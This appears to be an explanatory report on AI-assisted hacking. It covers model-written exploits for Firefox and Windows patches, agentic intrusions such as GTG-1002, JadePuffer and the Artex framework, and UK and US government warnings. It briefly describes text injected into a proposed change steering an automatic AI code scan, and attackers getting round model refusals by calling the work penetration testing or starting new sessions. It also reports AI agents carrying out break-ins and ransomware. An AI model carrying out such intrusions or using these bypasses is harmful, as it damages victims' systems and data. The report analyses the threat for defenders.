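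In the plugin's documentation, Anthropic warns that anyone who can add text or code to a proposed change can steer the automatic scan on GitHub and make it run that code. It advises projects to use the scan only if they trust everyone with permission to add code. By default, the scan fails on changes from a *fork*, a contributor's own copy of the project. Strangers normally contribute to open-source projects through forks, so this default protects maintainers but leaves the changes they have most reason to check unscanned.

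## How far attackers have used the same capability

The attack on AI scanners was a demonstration by researchers, but criminals and spies have used AI against real victims. In the best-documented cases, they used it to break into systems through familiar kinds of weakness. There is much less public evidence that they have used AI to find previously unknown flaws, the ability Anthropic announced in February.

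AI can also help an attacker turn a published patch into an exploit, carry out an intrusion (from finding a way in to copying the data), and run intrusions against many targets at once. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another.

Claude Code Security mainly helps the owners of code find unknown flaws before attackers do. It can't install patches that a company has put off installing, and each flaw it helps an open-source project fix gives attackers another patch to study. It may close some of the ways into a company's systems, but only those that rely on mistakes in code the company has scanned, so an attacker could still get in with a stolen password.

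### Turning patches into exploits

In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how quickly models could write exploits for N-days. This used to take specialists weeks. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis, the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of 25 flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

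The researchers gave six models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages. Each model worked on an isolated machine without internet access. For each fix, the model received the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld Mozilla's private bug report and the test that came with the fix.

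Each model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which confirmed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file the program could not normally access.

Windows was harder because Microsoft keeps its source code private, so the models had to compare compiled programs. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. An exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

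| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 1 | 13 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, counting the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in API fees, or about $2,000 each. An attacker can reuse an exploit, so one that worked on 1,000 unpatched machines would have cost about $2 per machine to write.

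The public models did much worse, even though Anthropic had switched off their safeguards for the test. Opus 4.6, the model behind the February research, produced one Firefox exploit. Opus 4.8 came close to a Windows exploit several times but never completed one. Both were also less reliable. In 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each triggered only one that consistently.

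Testing without safeguards gives a rough idea of what attackers could do with an open-weight model of similar ability.

The results also cast doubt on Microsoft's ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". A company that uses these ratings to decide which patches can wait may be postponing the wrong ones.

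Xiao and colleagues point out that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine by itself. In a real browser, an attacker who gets through the engine usually has further defences to break. Every Windows flaw in the test was useful only to an attacker who could already run programs on the machine.

Their conclusion that a lone operator can now exploit a month's patches "in a single afternoon" therefore goes somewhat beyond the results. Mythos Preview produced no exploit for ten of the Firefox flaws and 13 of the Windows ones, and was not on general sale. Anthropic also sells security tools, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks. But automated checks confirmed each success, which makes the counts hard to dispute, and an attacker may need only one of the eight.

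### Open-source fixes are public before users have them

Outsiders can normally start comparing the old and new versions of Windows on the day Microsoft releases a patch, which is also the day customers can install it. Open-source fixes are often public before any release contains them, as happened with Ghostscript in February, so attackers can start work before users can update.

Firefox is one of the faster cases, with a median wait of 19 days for the flaws in the study. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit ready 18 days before Mozilla released the fixed version.

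The table compares an attacker who needs 30 days to write an exploit with one who needs a day. The 19-day figure for open-source software comes from Firefox, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Software | Days from public fix to installation | Days at risk if the exploit takes 30 days | Days at risk if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed source, installed a week after release | 7 | 0 | 6 |
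| Open source, installed a week after release | 26 | 0 | 25 |
| Open source, installed 60 days after release | 79 | 49 | 78 |

People who wait 60 days to update were already at risk, and faster exploits increase that risk. The change is bigger for people who update within a week. They used to be safe from an attacker who needed a month, but if the software is open source, they are now at risk for 25 days. Most of that time passes before they can install a release, so only the project can shorten it. Mozilla has started to do this by publishing its smaller updates about weekly instead of monthly.

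Installing every patch at once also carries a risk. Johnson (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that widespread patching of AI-found flaws seems to have been partly responsible for recent outages in the United States. A hospital that tests each update for a week before installing it is trying to avoid such outages.

### Intrusions by AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, to which Anthropic later added Claude Code Security. Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against such attacks, reports in *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* that the AI followed a script but orchestrated the attack autonomously. It mapped the targets' systems, exploited vulnerabilities, moved from system to system and analysed the intelligence it collected.

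In the campaign, an AI carried out an intrusion, which requires more than finding a flaw in source code. Anthropic was able to intervene because the group was using its service rather than an open-weight model.

By July 2026, criminals were trying something similar. The security company Sysdig uncovered JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out. When part of its exploit code needed changing, the agent rewrote it in 31 seconds and continued. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could do the same.

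The attack was also clumsy. Ransomware normally encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key, but this agent failed to encrypt the data in a way that allowed recovery. That is worse for the victim than ordinary ransomware, because nobody can restore the data. The agent may also have invented the bitcoin address for the payment. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes researchers who found basic mistakes in many early AI-assisted attacks, such as prompts left behind in the malicious software.

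In the same month, a developer known as Autumn-27 published Artex, an open-source penetration-testing program. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents tries to achieve it with little further help. The developer said Artex was for authorised tests, but attackers were using it by August.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, describes attacks on banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others around the world. In some, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

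The alert also said that an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The version of the text in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. Attempted sign-ins are much less serious than actual access, so the later wording matters a lot for anyone using this case to measure the damage.

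The developer removed Artex from GitHub on 8 October, but people had already copied it. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), internet scans between 1 June and 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, and 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

### The warnings from Britain and the United States

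On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the rise to programs like Artex, which test a target's internet-facing systems one after another. Some attacks caused outages, and others gave the attackers access to victims' systems.

The officials wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But attackers could now work faster, search more thoroughly and keep going at low cost. The officials said good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. They also said the programs are easy to detect because they generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, although later ones may be quieter. The FBI is less reassured by easy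 detection, because a three-hour attack gives defenders little time to respond to an alarm.

The NCSC's confidence in good practice is reasonable, but many organisations may find that practice hard to follow. A company might have an old supplier portal that nobody has looked at for years. The portal was always a weakness, but it mattered less when an attacker had to spend a day examining it. An agent can check it in minutes, along with thousands of others.

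Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not by then seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI against weaknesses that organisations had left open for years, which would also explain why the attacks were faster but not novel.

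The FBI followed on 5 December with a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires. The bureau said attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. The attackers quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system. The FBI therefore advises organisations to start with the weaknesses that lead to their most important systems, instead of fixing weaknesses in order of severity. It also recommends that systems automatically block stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

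The warning gave no number of incidents and, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), didn't identify the attackers or the agencies attacked. CISA, the US agency that protects civilian government networks, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The New York Times reported that US officials increasingly suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex in recent attacks on government systems, and Beijing denied this (InternetUA's *ФБР* (2026)).

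These warnings are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are happening and that investigators are seeing more of them, but weaker evidence of how much total harm has increased. An attacker who switches from breaking in by hand to using Artex increases the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the number of victims. Investigators may also be identifying more cases because they now know what to look for.

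The NCSC had earlier forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would remain involved. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, though sometimes only lightly. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the operator named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks such groups, said the agent found and exploited a vulnerability within 90 minutes. The attack wasn't especially advanced, so it doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests that an attacker can do serious damage with less skill than the NCSC expected.

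### The models attackers chose

Artex has no model of its own, so each user connects it to one, which can be a closed model such as Claude or GPT or an open-weight one. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models, from China, were by far the most common in the copies that attackers controlled. They were capable enough and relatively cheap, and they had no obvious safeguards when a user described the work as penetration testing.

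CrowdStrike has seen the same preference. Loui said the safeguards on older DeepSeek models were easy to get around, and that an attacker who was refused could just start a new session. NCSC officials also mentioned "cheap, capable open models", along with illegal resellers of access to commercial models.

This strongly supports Bressers's objection that attackers shut out by one company would go elsewhere. They did, and they didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview for these attacks. A good *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, made up for much of the difference.

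Safeguards on the best models may still be useful. Some attackers may have chosen DeepSeek partly because other models refused, in which case the safeguards left them with weaker tools. The resellers also suggest that some attackers still want commercial models and have trouble getting them directly. But a weaker model is enough to find an unprotected web service, so safeguards on the best models matter more for work that weaker ones can't yet do, such as writing the Windows exploits in Anthropic's study.

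### The same share of twice as many flaws

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of recorded flaws passed 100,000 that year. That was more than twice the total for 2025. In November, the French technology site Clubic reported that, by VulnCheck's count, the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while 1.4% of the 2025 total, which was under 50,000, is less than 700. If the share stayed the same, attackers exploited more than twice as many flaws. A hospital that patches exploited flaws first would then have more than twice as many urgent cases to check against its own systems.

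The 1,400 is a calculation, though, and a direct count is lower. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, counted 674 flaws that public catalogues newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. It also counted 57,883 new CVE records in the same period but deliberately does not divide one number by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE records, so the number of records can rise even if the number of flaws doesn't. The catalogues also date each flaw from when they listed it as exploited, which may be years after its CVE record was issued.

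The current share could be too low because attackers take time to exploit flaws and investigators take time to detect it. If Zero Day Clock and Abdullahi are counting the same records, about 42,000 of the year's flaws were recorded after early September. By mid-November, attackers had had little time to use those flaws, and investigators had had even less time to notice any attacks.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher took this as a sign that AI was helping vulnerability research more than exploitation for now. That may be right, but 1% isn't far below the 1.4% for all flaws. If the two figures are comparable, attackers find AI-discovered flaws nearly as useful as the rest.

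The amount of exploit code on public websites is a poor guide to what attackers can do. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% higher than in 2025. AI caused some of the increase, but fake exploits had become common, and submissions were most often rejected because they contained no exploit code.

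The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of organisations and another against a single embassy. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with a large impact. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 31% of breaches in Verizon's annual study of data breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. These figures don't establish how much of the increase was due to AI.

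### Whether a scan could have stopped the attacks

Judging whether a tool like Claude Code Security could have prevented an attack requires knowing which weakness the attacker used, who controlled the code and whether a patch already existed. The public warnings rarely include all of these details for a particular victim.

Suppose that out of 100 intrusions, 40 began with a flaw in the victim's own web application, 30 with a flaw for which the victim hadn't installed the available patch, and 30 with a stolen password. A perfect scan of the victims' own code could have prevented at most 40. If the victims had used a scanner that found half of those flaws and had fixed them in time, they would have prevented 20. These numbers are invented, and there is no good public estimate of the real ones.

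The FBI's November alert lists the ways in which attackers using Artex got into their targets. Most are mistakes in web applications, such as a service that doesn't check who is asking for data, or an administrator's password left in code that every visitor downloads. Others are stolen or weak passwords and too much trust between connected systems. The list doesn't show how often attackers used each one.

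Many of those mistakes, especially the errors in access control, are the kind Claude Code Security is meant to find. The recent attacks therefore give some support to Anthropic's argument that owners should scan their code before attackers test it. They give less support to concentrating on hard-to-find flaws in famous open-source projects, since attackers got in through neglected portals and supplier systems.

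The Argentine case also makes it harder to say whether attackers have already used AI to find zero-days. The agent exploited an *SQL injection* flaw, which lets an outsider pass commands to a database. If the flaw was in the organisation's own software and nobody there knew about it, then the AI technically found a zero-day during an attack. If it was in a commercial product with an available patch, it was an N-day. It is unclear from Loui's account which it was. The NCSC could call the flaw familiar in either case, because programmers have known for decades how to prevent this type.

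Evidence of an attacker using AI to find a new flaw in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel or a browser, would be more relevant to the February debate. VulnCheck's 1% isn't such evidence, because researchers may have found and published those flaws before anyone attacked them. Investigators normally can't tell from an exploit how its author found the flaw, so they would probably need the attacker's prompts or logs. Criminals sometimes leave these behind by mistake, but a careful intelligence agency is much less likely to.
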